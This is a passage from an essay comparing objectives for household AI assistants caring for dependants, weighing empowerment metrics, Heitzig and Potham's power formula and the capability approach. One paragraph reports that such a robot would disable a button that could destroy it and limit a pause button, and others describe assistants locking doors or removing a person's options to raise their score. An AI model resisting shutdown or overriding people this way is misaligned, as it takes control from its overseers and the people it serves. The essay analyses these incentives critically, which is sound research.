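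The two sides disagree mostly about killing and sacrifice, and less about pain. McMahan reports in *Eating meat* that none of his students has been willing to accept that the suffering of people with severe congenital impairments matters less. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, however, he finds it plausible that the reason not to cause suffering is weaker for beings with very limited psychological capacities, and he considers whether most animals fall between these beings and persons. Even a weaker reason would justify giving the infant his painkiller if the alternative were an unused room. Summed empowerment provides no reason at all to relieve his pain, so it gives his suffering less weight than it gets from the philosophers whom disability advocates have criticised most.

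Empowerment is also a poor measure of what those philosophers value. A robot vacuum cleaner that can choose among 64 places to go in the house has six bits of empowerment, twice as many as the adult who owns it, but it cannot feel pain or reason about what to do. The formula can measure the control of anything that acts, so the list of beings that matter has to come from somewhere else.

McMahan's *Radical Cognitive Limitation* compares beings with unequal abilities by distinguishing a being's welfare from its fortune, which is how well it is doing relative to what its own capacities make possible. Suppose the dog could reach 10 on a welfare scale and the adult could reach 100. If the dog is at 8 and the adult is at 60, the dog has the better fortune. If an injury takes the dog down to 3, its fortune is worse than the adult's, and equality of fortune gives the assistant a reason to help it.

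McMahan rejects the more familiar standard of what is normal for a species. Applied strictly, it would count infants as badly off because they lack adult minds. Adjusting it for age would imply that ordinary decline in extreme old age is no misfortune. His own standard avoids both results, but it requires estimating how good a life each being could have, which is much harder than counting reachable rooms. He expects its demands on behalf of animals to be modest, mainly that people leave them alone.

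### Care for someone who will stay dependent

Kittay rejects the search for a capacity that makes people matter. In a lecture, she described the life of her daughter Sesha, who was then in her early thirties. Sesha has cerebral palsy, cannot speak or walk on her own, and relies on others to feed, wash and dress her. She loves music and playing in water, and is affectionate and sociable.

In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay describes how a carer once wheeled Sesha, wrapped in a towel, from the bathroom to her bedroom through a corridor near the public area of her residence. The director saw this and objected that it offended Sesha's dignity. Staff soon made her a bedroom out of an equipment room further back.

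The move probably did not increase Sesha's control, since she could bring about no more from one room than from the other. It may not have improved her welfare either, because Kittay does not know whether Sesha felt any embarrassment. The director might have been betting that Sesha minded and would have chosen more privacy if she could. But Kittay believes that Sesha had dignity worth protecting even if she was incapable of minding. The care view differs here from the welfare view, which would give no reason to change the room if nobody felt better for it.

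Kittay discusses two ideas of dignity. In the first, dignity is a constraint on what anyone may do to a human being, whatever that person feels about it. In the second, which philosophers call empowerment, respecting someone's dignity means letting her exercise the capacity that gives her worth. This is different from the empowerment measured in bits, but it raises the same difficulty for Sesha, because if the capacity is rational choice, she may have none for others to empower.

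Kittay finds the source of dignity in relationships. Everyone who survives infancy does so because somebody looked after them, so each of us is "some mother's child", where the mother can be anyone who takes on the work. Good carers put aside their own wishes to attend to what the other person needs, often with no return. Kittay argues that this devotion makes sense only if the person has worth in herself, and that it also passes the carer's own worth on to her. Injuring someone therefore also injures those who care for her. Sesha has this kind of dignity as fully as anyone else, and Kittay denies that Sesha's life is a tragedy, which Martha Nussbaum's theory would suggest it is.

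It is hard to base dignity on relationships when some beings have none. Kittay says that if nobody in a community would have cared for an abandoned newborn, the infant does not yet have equal dignity in her strong sense, though it may share in the dignity of the human group. She adds that some people in our society would have cared for it, and that their willingness is enough. It is still uncomfortable to make an infant's standing depend on whether anyone would care for it. A welfare view would count its hunger and cold either way.

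Pets present the opposite problem. Matti Häyry, in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (2016), notes that people nurse their pets, treat them as family and mourn them. If relationships confer worth, he sees no reason to leave them out. He concludes that Kittay's argument depends on a prior conviction that all humans count as moral equals and animals do not. In her lecture, however, Kittay grants animals a dignity suited to their own form of life, which she says is neither lesser nor greater than ours.

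Kittay does not offer an objective that engineers could program. The computer science writer Brian Christian comes closer in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), where he asks how far existing methods for training AI resemble care. He sees a resemblance in systems that infer a person's goal and adopt it as their own. Eighteen-month-old children do this when they open a door for an adult whose hands are full. But a child with limited motor skills or an old person with limited mobility may not be able to show the system what they want. Carers also give help that nobody has asked for. Inferring goals can therefore fail the same people as measuring control does.

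Christian takes his standard of good care partly from stories about bad machines. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), a Machine feeds and houses everyone and destroys infants who seem likely to grow too strong for the life it provides. Christian concludes that a carer has to accept people as they are, and also empower them to look after one another and eventually to do without care. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt", a house does so much for two children that they are horrified at the thought of tying their own shoes.

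An empowerment objective could avoid both failures, but only because people lose control in both stories. Killing a strong infant would destroy a great deal of future control, and children who can tie their own shoes can do more than children who depend on a machine. The objective still gives an assistant no reason to accept someone who has little control and will not gain more.

Christian quotes the poet Kahlil Gibran, who compared parents to bows that send their children out like arrows, and admits that hospice care "cannot have this exact character". He thinks it keeps something of the same spirit, because the carer still prepares the person for an experience of her own, even if that experience is death. This idea is too vague to serve as a reward for an AI system, but it does give an assistant a reason to stay with the grandmother when nothing can make her more capable.

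### Who decides what is good for a dependant?

Defenders of agency-preserving objectives can reply that welfare and care objectives invite paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Suppose the grandmother wants to walk in the garden on a cold evening. An assistant that maximises her comfort and safety may lock the door, while one that protects her control will leave it open. In Forster's story, a woman mentions that she feels unwell, and equipment drops from the ceiling to take her temperature and give her medicine while she lies powerless. A designer who rewarded the Machine for her health might not object to this treatment.

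Carers have to refuse some requests, and Christian asks what could justify this. A carer may have aims of her own, such as keeping a child alive. She may act for the child's later self, who will be grateful that she stopped him from putting a metal object in an electrical socket. She may put a person's higher goals before lower ones, or rely on an objective view of what is good for that person. Christian notes that wanting and liking involve separate systems in the brain, so people can want things they do not enjoy.

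He doesn't choose among these grounds, and they work less well for the grandmother than for a child. She may have no later self who could look back with gratitude. If her goals change every hour, the assistant would have to decide which goal is higher. A carer's aims could include a quiet evening, and the assistant might learn to serve that aim at the grandmother's expense.

Kittay recognises the danger of judging for others. She discusses people with dwarfism who chose to be thrown in contests. Many observers thought this degrading, but the participants said it gave them an income and the satisfaction of work when few other jobs were open to them. Kittay says an outsider's view may be suspect in such a case. But she adds that some of the worst abuse makes people so used to mistreatment that they stop objecting, and then someone else has to say that it is wrong. Even the most committed relatives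 may find it hard to separate a severely disabled person's interests from their own attitudes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Paternalism is a serious objection to welfare and care objectives, but it is weaker when a person cannot make the choice at all. Somebody had to decide which bedroom Sesha would use, and leaving her near the public area would also have been a decision on her behalf. Likewise, somebody has to decide whether the infant gets a painkiller, and withholding it would also be a decision on his behalf.

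A measure of control does not avoid paternalism either. An assistant that maximised the grandmother's empowerment would oppose the drug that made her drowsy, even if she asked for it. Du and colleagues' copilot in Lunar Lander showed a simple form of this problem when it hovered and kept the player from landing.

The objection is strongest for people who can still make some choices, as the grandmother can on her better days. An assistant with a welfare objective can bring her a blanket without overriding her, because she can push it away. Locking the garden door does override her, so the objective would need another rule or reward to stop the assistant from locking it.

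## The reply that a fairer formula protects the least powerful

Several objections so far concern an assistant that adds up everyone's empowerment, so that a bit for the adult counts as much as a bit for the infant. Defenders could give up the adding and keep the rest. Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that gives the most weight to whoever has the least power. It also measures power by the goals a person could attain, an idea they take partly from the economist Amartya Sen. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets out an earlier version of the formula, which differs in some ways that matter for dependants.

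### From one goal to one person's power

The formula starts from a list of goals that a person might have. A goal is a set of situations that would satisfy it, so "the lamp is on" covers every situation in which the lamp is on. The assistant does not guess which goal the person really has. It uses a model of how she would act if she had each one, including her likely mistakes, and works out her chance of success. Her capability for a goal is

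C = 1 if the present situation satisfies the goal

C = γ × (expected value of C one step later) if it does not

and C is 0 if time runs out first. Since γ is slightly below 1, C is the probability of attaining the goal, marked down for delay. Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of C from axioms, but several formulas fit those axioms and they simply chose the simplest.

A person's individual power combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

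I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

If she can attain any one of eight goals with certainty, she has 3 bits, as she would under empowerment.

Under the axioms behind this formula, all goals count alike, and adding a goal she has no chance of attaining changes nothing. Delaying every goal equally leaves comparisons between situations unchanged, which restricts the formula to powers of C. Power in unconnected parts of life adds up, which requires the logarithm. For example, four options in the kitchen and two in the garden make 2 + 1 = 3 bits. Reliability also matters. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses, so ζ must be greater than 1.

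Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, mainly for its symmetry. Someone with full control over k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and someone facing a single fixed outcome has none. With ζ = 2, someone whose outcome is pure chance has −log₂ k bits, as far below zero as full control is above it.

Unlike empowerment, the new measure falls when the grandmother forgets which button on her two-button panel is which. This example counts only two goals, having the radio on and having the lamp on, and ignores delay. When the panel works and she remembers the buttons, the new measure gives her log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. When worn contacts send a quarter of her presses to the wrong device, it gives her log₂(2 × 0.75²) = 0.17 bits, close to the 0.19 that empowerment gives her. When the panel works but she has forgotten which button is which, it gives her log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit, while empowerment still gives her a full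 bit.

These scores leave out any goal that her present situation already satisfies, as Heitzig and Potham do in some of their examples. Including such a goal would raise all three scores without changing their order.

### More weight for those with less

The power of a group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours the weakest. With ξ = 1, a person with no bits contributes 1 to the sum, a person with 3 bits contributes 1/8, and an immensely powerful person contributes almost nothing. The minus sign means that P rises as the sum shrinks. The assistant can shrink it most by helping the people who contribute most, who are those with the least power.

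Some of the axioms resemble the earlier ones. P does not depend on who holds which amount of power, more power for anyone raises P, and delaying everybody's goals equally does not reverse comparisons. Another axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the group leaves P unchanged, so one person's strength cannot make up for other people's weakness.

Either of two further axioms, together with the rest, determines the formula for P. Inequality aversion requires P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. Limited trade-off requires that, between two equally powerful people, some losses to one are too large for any gain to the other to offset. Simple addition satisfies neither axiom, because moving a bit of power from one person to another leaves the sum unchanged, and a large enough gain can always outweigh a loss.

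Suppose that ξ = 1, the adult has 3 bits and the infant has none. Then

Present situation: P = −log₂(1/8 + 1) = −0.17

One more bit for the adult: P = −log₂(1/16 + 1) = −0.09

One bit for the infant: P = −log₂(1/8 + 1/2) = 0.68

The adult's extra bit raises P by about 0.08, and the infant's raises it by about 0.85, ten times as much. Giving the infant a fifth of a bit would raise P more than giving the adult unlimited power, which would raise it by only 0.17.

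Heitzig and Potham also prove a guarantee about a person's last bit. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gains to k others who start with 1 bit each can make up for it, as long as

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, this protects each person against gains to one other person. Two people with 1 bit each contribute ½ + ½ = 1 to the sum. If one falls to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum exceeds 1 no matter how powerful the other becomes.

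With two others the guarantee fails. Three people with 1 bit each contribute a total of 1.5 to the sum. If one loses everything and the others rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1.25, which the assistant counts as an improvement. The infant is safer if the others are already powerful, because further gains to them can lower the sum by less. At ξ = 1, no gains to four people with 3 bits each could make up for the loss of his only bit.

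The 2025 paper used ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. Heitzig and Potham now leave the value open, and they accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to seven others with 1 bit each takes ξ = 3, and protecting it against gains to eight billion takes about 33. With ξ that high, the assistant would work almost entirely for whoever had the least power, if it could raise that person's score at all.

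The last step looks ahead. Long-term power is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

where E is the average over possible futures, the sum runs over time steps t, and γᵣ makes the distant future count for less. A larger η makes it harder to offset a period of low power with abundance at another time, and a larger ρ makes the assistant more averse to uncertainty.

The assistant favours actions that lead to a higher L but does not always take the one with the highest L. Heitzig and Potham expect their metric to miss some aspects of power, and an assistant that fully maximised the metric might damage those aspects. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly warns that a formal measure of empowerment may not be suitable for an AI to optimise.

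### The infant's cries and his earache

Under the fairer formula, the assistant would pass on the infant's cries before it unlocked a room for the adult. Suppose the infant lies quiet when he wants to be left alone and cries when he wants company. If somebody comes one time in five when he cries, he has log₂(1² + 0.2²) = 0.06 bits. If the assistant passes on his cries so that somebody comes four times in five, he has log₂(1² + 0.8²) = 0.71 bits. With the adult at 3 bits, passing on the cries raises P by 0.56, while unlocking the room raises it by 0.09.

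This result depends on the infant crying for company. Suppose instead that he cries half the time, whatever he would want. Somebody then comes 10% of the time, so his score is log₂(0.1² + 0.9²) = −0.29 bits. If the assistant passes on his cries, somebody comes 40% of the time and his score falls to log₂(0.4² + 0.6²) = −0.94 bits. A better response to his crying lowers his score because it makes what happens to him less predictable without making it depend on his goals. Accounting for bounded rationality helps a confused adult who needs clearer buttons, but it can lower the score of a being whose behaviour does not yet follow any goal.

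The earache raises a different problem, because no value of ξ helps if the painkiller leaves every C unchanged. Whether it changes any C depends on the list of goals. If the list includes being free of pain, treatment adds a goal that the infant attains with certainty, which raises his power from 0.06 to 1.03 bits and raises P by 0.82. The assistant would then strongly prefer fetching the painkiller to unlocking the room. But if the list also includes being in pain, treatment removes one attained goal as it adds another, and his score does not change.

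Designers could leave "being in pain" off the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham require every situation to satisfy at least one goal, but a painful afternoon at home could meet that requirement by satisfying "be at home". They suggest deriving the list from the generic human goals that language models have absorbed, which would presumably include freedom from pain far more often than its opposite. The assistant would still have no beliefs about what this particular infant wants, but it would give him the painkiller because it relied on a judgement about what is good for people in general.

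Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals can distort the metric, for example if one goal appears on the list in many more variations than another. As an alternative, they suggest treating every possible situation as a goal. No list would then be needed, but the metric would give relief no more weight than pain.

The definition of C does not require a person to bring about the goal by her own action. If somebody feeds the infant at noon no matter what the infant does, his capability for being fed by noon is close to 1. The metric therefore measures what others provide as well as what a person controls. This weakens the complaint that an agency-preserving objective ignores the needs of dependants, since reliable care can raise their scores.

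But it also blurs the difference between having choices and being moved through a routine. Suppose every situation counts as a goal, and a carer takes an infant from his cot to a bath, a meal and a nap. Ignoring delay, he attains four goals, counting the one he starts in, and has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone who could freely choose one of four outcomes would also have 2 bits. So would an infant whose routine was to be left cold, then wet, then alone in the dark. The 2025 paper suggested a list of goals on which each course of events satisfies exactly one. On that list, an infant with no influence over a fixed routine has 0 bits, whether he is cared for well or neglected.

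The dying grandmother fares worse under the fairer formula. The strong painkiller would still leave her unable to use either button. Even if freedom from pain counts as a third goal, she goes from two attainable goals to one, and her power falls from 1 bit to 0. The formula gives the most weight to this last bit. With her daughter at 3 bits, giving the grandmother the drug lowers P by 0.85.

Because all goals count alike, freedom from agony is worth the same as a lit lamp. If somebody switched on the radio for her, the drug's gains and losses would be equal under the formula. Designers could also list freedom from pain several times under different descriptions, but they would then be deciding how much it matters, which the axiom that all goals count alike was meant to avoid.

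### How many buttons to offer someone who makes mistakes

A robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's would not, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. They assume that a person with k options picks the one she intends with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably she chooses. The menu that gives her the most power then has about

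(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options. Here e^β is the odds that she picks the intended one of two options. With ζ = 2, the best number of options is therefore those odds minus one. If the adult picks correctly nine times in ten, her odds are 9 to 1 and the assistant should offer her eight options. Someone who picks correctly three times in four has odds of 3 to 1 and should get two.

The assistant can leave the grandmother with two buttons or take one away. A single button that always works gives her log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Two buttons give her log₂(2p²) bits, where p is the chance that she presses the one she intends. This is above zero only if p is more than 1/√2, or about 71%. If p is lower, the assistant scores higher by taking a button away.

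Suppose she presses the intended button 70% of the time and is as likely to want the lamp as the radio. She gets what she wants 70% of the time with two buttons and 50% of the time with one. Yet the formula gives two buttons a score of −0.03 bits and one button a score of 0. This small difference would barely affect an assistant that does not always take the best-scoring action. But if she presses the intended button only 60% of the time, the gap in favour of one button grows to about half a bit, even though she would still get what she wants more often with two.

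The preference for reliability causes this. With ζ = 1.5 the threshold falls to 63%, and as ζ approaches 1 it approaches 50%, where her presses are no better than chance. The symmetry argument for ζ = 2 does not depend on how people with dementia live or what they would prefer, so it is a poor reason to take away her button.

Giving the grandmother a single button could still be kind. If she wants the radio nine days in ten, a radio button alone would give her what she wants on those days, and it might spare her the distress of pressing the wrong button. But the assistant does not know which device she usually wants, so it would score a panel with only a lamp button just as highly, and the formula does not count her distress. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the assistant learns which goals are likely and gives them more weight. The assistant could then work out which button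 to keep, but this would mean abandoning the hypothesis that it needs no beliefs about people's actual goals.

The formula also rewards helping her choose well. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that gains by labelling its buttons and committing to follow the labels. If picture labels raised the grandmother's accuracy from 70% to 90%, the two-button panel would be worth 0.70 bits, much more than a single button.

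Asking the grandmother to confirm her choice could also help. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and the robot asks for one confirmation before it acts. Under their formula, two confirmations are best for someone who errs three times in ten. After an adjustment for delay, they raise her chance of getting what she wants from 69% to 86%, and two buttons are again better than one. The calculation assumes that each press goes wrong independently, but if the grandmother has mixed up the two buttons, she will repeat her mistake when asked to confirm.

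Heitzig and Potham do not estimate β for anyone with dementia, but *Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool* offers some indirect evidence. Twenty-eight people with early-stage Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia completed the same questionnaire about end-of-life care twice, about 15 days apart. Their two sets of answers on the importance of quality of life correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.81 for healthy older adults. Random answers would not have matched so well, though consistent answers do not prove that people chose what they intended. Another ten people with dementia did not complete the questionnaire both times, and they may have been more impaired. Even so, an assistant that assumed low reliability from a diagnosis alone could take away choices that many people can still make.

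### Evidence and open questions

Heitzig and Potham support their formula with proofs and small invented situations. The 2025 paper also reports a simulation in which a robot shared a grid with one simulated person, who was behind a locked door. The robot did not know where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. Because there was only one person on the grid, the simulation could not test how the formula divides help between more and less powerful people.

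Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating the metric at larger scale and testing the approach, but it does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. They say the approach needs trials with real people and that independent critics should search it for faults. They worry in particular that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour. Dependants would be especially exposed to such errors. If the model underestimated how reliably the grandmother chose, the assistant could gain by removing her options, and it would then have fewer chances to see her choose well.

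People who rely heavily on the assistant also give it a reason to keep itself running. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it. It leaves a pause button working only if the chance that she presses it at each step is below about one in eleven, because each pause reduces her power. The more a household's weakest members depend on the assistant, the stronger this incentive becomes. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might break down at any time, so that it avoids making people too dependent on it.

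They also leave open who counts as human, and the formula cannot protect anyone it excludes, such as the dog. However, AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, described a project that Heitzig led in early 2026 as being about the power of humans "or sentient beings in general". If the household's formula included the dog, the dog would get the same priority as a human with equally little power.

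## The capability approach and people who need others to act for them

Heitzig and Potham give every goal on their list equal weight, so for the dying grandmother, freedom from agony counts for no more than a lit lamp. Amartya Sen, who inspired part of their idea, also measures what people could attain, but he considers whether it is worth attaining. He introduced this capability approach in a 1979 lecture, and it has most influenced the study of poverty and development. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned it into a theory of what a just society owes each of its members, including those who will always need others to act for them.

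### Why Sen measures opportunities

The usual measures of well-being are what people have and how satisfied they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* uses a bicycle to illustrate Sen's objection to both. A bicycle gives most people transport, but it gives none to a person without legs, even if she happens to be delighted with it. Sen therefore looks at functionings, the things a person is or does, such as being well nourished or getting to work. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning that the person has reason to value.

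Conversion factors are the conditions that determine how much a person can do with a given resource, such as a bicycle. Sen's list includes illness and disability, climate and pollution, public services, local customs, and how a family divides food and care. A person with intestinal parasites needs extra food to be as well nourished as someone without them. A disabled person who needs costly equipment to get about can do less than her neighbour on the same income, and may also find it harder to earn money.

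A government that maximised total satisfaction would treat her worse still. It would spend each dollar where it produced the most satisfaction, which would move money away from sick and disabled people. An assistant that maximises summed empowerment has the same bias. Suppose an hour of its help adds one bit of empowerment for the adult daughter in a household and a tenth of a bit for her mother. The assistant will keep helping the daughter as long as each further hour adds more than a tenth of a bit for her. For Sen, the mother's slow progress would mean she needs more hours than her daughter to reach the same capability.

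Asking people whether they are satisfied has a different fault. People who have long been deprived often stop wanting what they cannot expect to get. If the grandmother has given up hoping for visitors, she might tell the assistant that she is content.

Sen also objected that the political philosopher John Rawls first looked for principles of justice among people who could all contribute to society, and left disability for later. He argued that disability is far from abnormal, and that a theory built without disabled people may exclude them permanently. A similar risk faces researchers who develop assistants with programmers, game players and software agents, and plan to extend them to dependants afterwards.

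### What an option is worth

Sen does not measure capability by counting options, since a tenth brand of washing powder does much less for a person than the chance to vote. He also argues that ridding an area of malaria increases its residents' capability, even though they have no more options than before, because they can no longer choose to live with malaria.

Similarly, giving the infant a painkiller can leave his score under Heitzig and Potham's formula unchanged, but in Sen's terms he is better off because the life now open to him is better.

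Someone then has to decide how much each functioning matters. Sen thinks that people can often agree on what to do without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose four people count a unit of literacy as worth a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth of a unit of health. Call this weight w. One unit of literacy with two of health beats two of literacy with one of health by

(w + 2) − (2w + 1) = 1 − w

which is above zero for all four of them. Designers could settle the choice between the painkiller and the unused room in the same way, since hardly anyone would give the room more weight.

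Sen leaves harder cases to public discussion and democratic decision among the people concerned. This respects people who can join the discussion, but the infant and the grandmother cannot, so how much their comfort counted would depend on how well others spoke for them.

### Nussbaum's list and threshold

Nussbaum does not leave the choice of capabilities open. She names ten that every person should have:

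1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind, with the education this takes, having pleasurable experiences and avoiding needless pain.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and forming attachments.
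6. Practical reason: forming a view of what is good and planning one's life.
7. Affiliation: living with others and having their respect as an equal.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, owning property and working on equal terms with others.

Affection, play and freedom from pain require much less agency than practical reason and control over one's environment, and Nussbaum's list includes them in their own right. She can therefore value the infant's pleasure in his rattle without appealing to any power it may bring him later.

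Governments must bring everyone up to a minimum level, or threshold, of each capability. Neither more of another capability nor gains to other people can make up for a shortfall. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives weaker protection, because gains to enough other people can outweigh the loss of someone's last bit. With a threshold, gains to people who already have enough could not outweigh the infant's need for pain relief, however many people gained.

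But Nussbaum leaves the level of the threshold to democratic debate, and according to the encyclopedia, no country yet meets it. An assistant would need a specific threshold for each capability, and a rule for choosing between the infant and his grandmother when both are below the threshold and it can help only one.

### One standard for everyone

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum applies her list of capabilities to people with severe cognitive disabilities. Silvers and Stein summarise and criticise her argument in *Disability and the Social Contract*. Nussbaum objects that social contract theories, which base rules on what people would agree to for their mutual advantage, conflate the people who choose the rules with the people the rules should benefit. As a result, she argues, those who cannot bargain, or who cost more than they produce, get help only because some of the bargainers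 happen to care about them.

Nussbaum discusses three people: Kittay's daughter Sesha; Michael Bérubé's son Jamie, who has Down syndrome and loves the Beatles; and her own nephew Arthur, who has Asperger and Tourette syndromes, understands relativity and has few social skills. She expects none of them to repay what society spends on educating them. She argues that society should spend it anyway, to bring each as close as possible to the level of capability typical of the human species.

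Nussbaum's standard differs from McMahan's, which compares a being's welfare with what its own capacities make possible. Sesha might count as fortunate by McMahan's standard while falling well short of Nussbaum's. A single standard for everyone has a practical advantage, because a government cannot excuse itself by setting a lower target for people who are expensive to help.

Some people need another person to exercise certain capabilities on the list for them. In *The Capabilities of People with Cognitive Disabilities* (2009), Nussbaum argues that if someone cannot vote even with assistance, a guardian should vote on her behalf, because leaving her without a vote would treat her as less than an equal citizen. The guardian's vote increases her empowerment in bits only if the guardian responds to something she does. Heitzig and Potham's metric could count the vote, because their C covers whatever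 other people reliably provide. The vote fits less easily with the idea of a capability as an opportunity to choose. If the guardian makes every choice, the woman has something closer to a functioning, that of being represented.

Nussbaum usually wants governments to provide opportunities and let people decline them, so that a believer can fast and a monk can remain celibate. For children, she often aims at the functioning itself. Her reason in *Women and Human Development* (2000) is that people have many adult capabilities only because they exercised them when young. A child free to skip school might never learn to read, and would then have fewer choices as an adult.

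A simpler reason applies to infants. A bottle within reach gives an infant no opportunity if she cannot lift it, so the assistant has to make sure she is fed. The grandmother may also become unable to use what is within her reach, but she will not grow into new capabilities, so Nussbaum's argument about childhood practice does not cover her. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, points out that Nussbaum is sometimes willing to promote functioning in adults too, for instance in health, which Nussbaum considers good independently of choice. That would justify keeping the grandmother warm and free of pain even when she cannot ask for it.

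### Does the list leave people out?

Kittay, responding to a 2002 article by Nussbaum, thinks Nussbaum's list of capabilities leaves out her daughter, Sesha. Nussbaum wrote in the article that a life with no possibility of exercising certain fundamental capabilities is not fully human if enough of them are missing. Because Nussbaum also doesn't let one capability make up for the lack of another, Kittay infers that someone who can never reason about how to live, or take part in politics, falls below the norm however much music and affection her life contains. Nussbaum calls Sesha's life human but tragic.

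Kittay also saw it that way when she first learned how severe her daughter's impairments were, but she now locates the tragedy in a society that fails to include people like Sesha. The director who moved Sesha to a more private bedroom had worked around 1960 in a state institution, where staff marched ten or twelve naked men at a time into a large room and hosed them down, though the men's impairments did not make this necessary. Kittay expects that any norm of human functioning used as the basis of dignity will exclude someone.

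Nussbaum can reply that the threshold sets a target for help and does not rank people. The encyclopedia supports this reading, since on its account she denies that a life lacking one of the capabilities is less than human. But Silvers and Stein cite a passage in *Frontiers of Justice* that puts a flourishing life worthy of human dignity out of Sesha's reach. A shortfall is a reason to help someone when society could do more for her, but when nothing more would help, the norm adds only the judgement that her life is deficient. Designers could avoid making that judgement by using the list only to decide what an assistant should provide.

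Silvers and Stein worry about how pursuing a norm affects people in practice. Once cochlear implants exist, deaf people come under pressure to use them in place of sign language interpreters. Many people who have had surgery to look more normal did not find the result worth the pain. Nussbaum would let people refuse such interventions, but others may still blame them. An assistant built to bring the grandmother up to the norm might drill her on her two buttons every morning, even if the drill upset her and she forgot it by noon. Silvers and Stein add that Nussbaum's list does not guarantee disabled people a place in ordinary social life. Officials could defend a separate institution as protection from humiliation, even though isolation may put its residents at greater risk of abuse.

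Begon looks at people who can state their own objections to Nussbaum's list. The list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, which asexual people do not want and, Begon argues, in some cases cannot have. It also includes imagining another person's situation, which many autistic people find difficult. Many in both groups regard their lives as complete. Nussbaum wants a list that people with very different values could all endorse, so she must either drop these items or leave out people who will never agree that a dignified life requires them. Offering a cure does not solve the problem, because the reason for offering it would still be that their lives lack something essential.

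Begon would therefore replace opportunities for particular functionings with control over central areas of life. A deaf person would have a claim to whatever she needed for the sensory life she wanted, such as an implant, or an interpreter and visible traffic signals. This serves deaf, autistic and asexual people better than Nussbaum's version, but it serves the infant worse, because he cannot control his medical care and his claim to a painkiller does not depend on any choice he could make about it. Begon says that few impairments leave a person with only one option in an area of life, but advanced dementia may be one of them.

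In *Respecting Human Dignity*, Stark (2009) doubts that Nussbaum's theory includes more people than the social contract does. If the ability to reason is part of what gives people dignity, then a state may force rules on them only if it can justify those rules to them. A contract does this by showing what reasonable people would accept. Nussbaum relies instead on an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks endorse the list of capabilities for their own reasons. But this is also an agreement among people who can give and weigh reasons, so Sesha has no part in it.

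Nussbaum might answer that those who agree can do so on Sesha's behalf. Stark points out that Nussbaum rejected this answer when contract theorists gave it. Nussbaum objected that if reasoners act as trustees for other people, those people's interests count only because the reasoners care about them.

Stark argues convincingly about who gets to approve the list, but does not show that the list gives dependants too little. Able adults will write the objective of any household assistant, whichever theory they follow, and they can include a claim to pain relief that does not depend on the infant's consent. Leaving this to them alone becomes dangerous when their interests conflict with the infant's, for example if his crying keeps them awake and a sedative would stop it.

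### A formal model for AI

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) turn the capability approach into a mathematical model of what it means for an AI system to help someone. They intend the model to give AI developers and ethicists precise shared terms, not to be programmed into a machine.

The model starts from a person's resources x, her characteristics c, such as eyesight or strong legs, and the conditions of her society s, such as libraries and social norms. She also chooses a way of using her resources, f. Together these give a list of functionings:

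b = f(x; s, c)

Her freedom Q is the set of every b she could achieve by choosing differently among the resources and uses open to her. Each b amounts to a way of living. London and Heidari judge these ways of living by two standards. The first, r(b), rates her access to each basic capability on Nussbaum's list. The second, v(b), rates how well the life meets each of her own considered goals. Both give several numbers rather than a single total, so a gain in one respect does not automatically cancel a loss in another.

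Two smaller sets follow:

Q* = the b in Q for which r(b) reaches the threshold θ on every basic capability

M = the b in Q that no other b in Q beats by her own values

One b beats another if it is at least as good for all her goals and better for at least one. An interaction is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

Condition 1: Q* does not become empty.

Condition 2: for every b in M, she can still reach some b′ that is at least as good for each of her goals.

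Suppose the grandmother has three ways of living open to her on one of her better days. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5 for both health and affiliation.

| Way of living | Health | Affiliation | Her goal: the garden | Her goal: music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden walks, then the radio with her family | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Indoors all day, then the radio with her family | 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
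| Alone in her room | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Q* consists of the two ways of living with her family, of which only the one with garden walks is in M. If the assistant locks the garden door to protect her health, she can still live indoors with her family, so Q* is not empty and Condition 1 holds. Condition 2 fails because none of her remaining options is as good by her own values.

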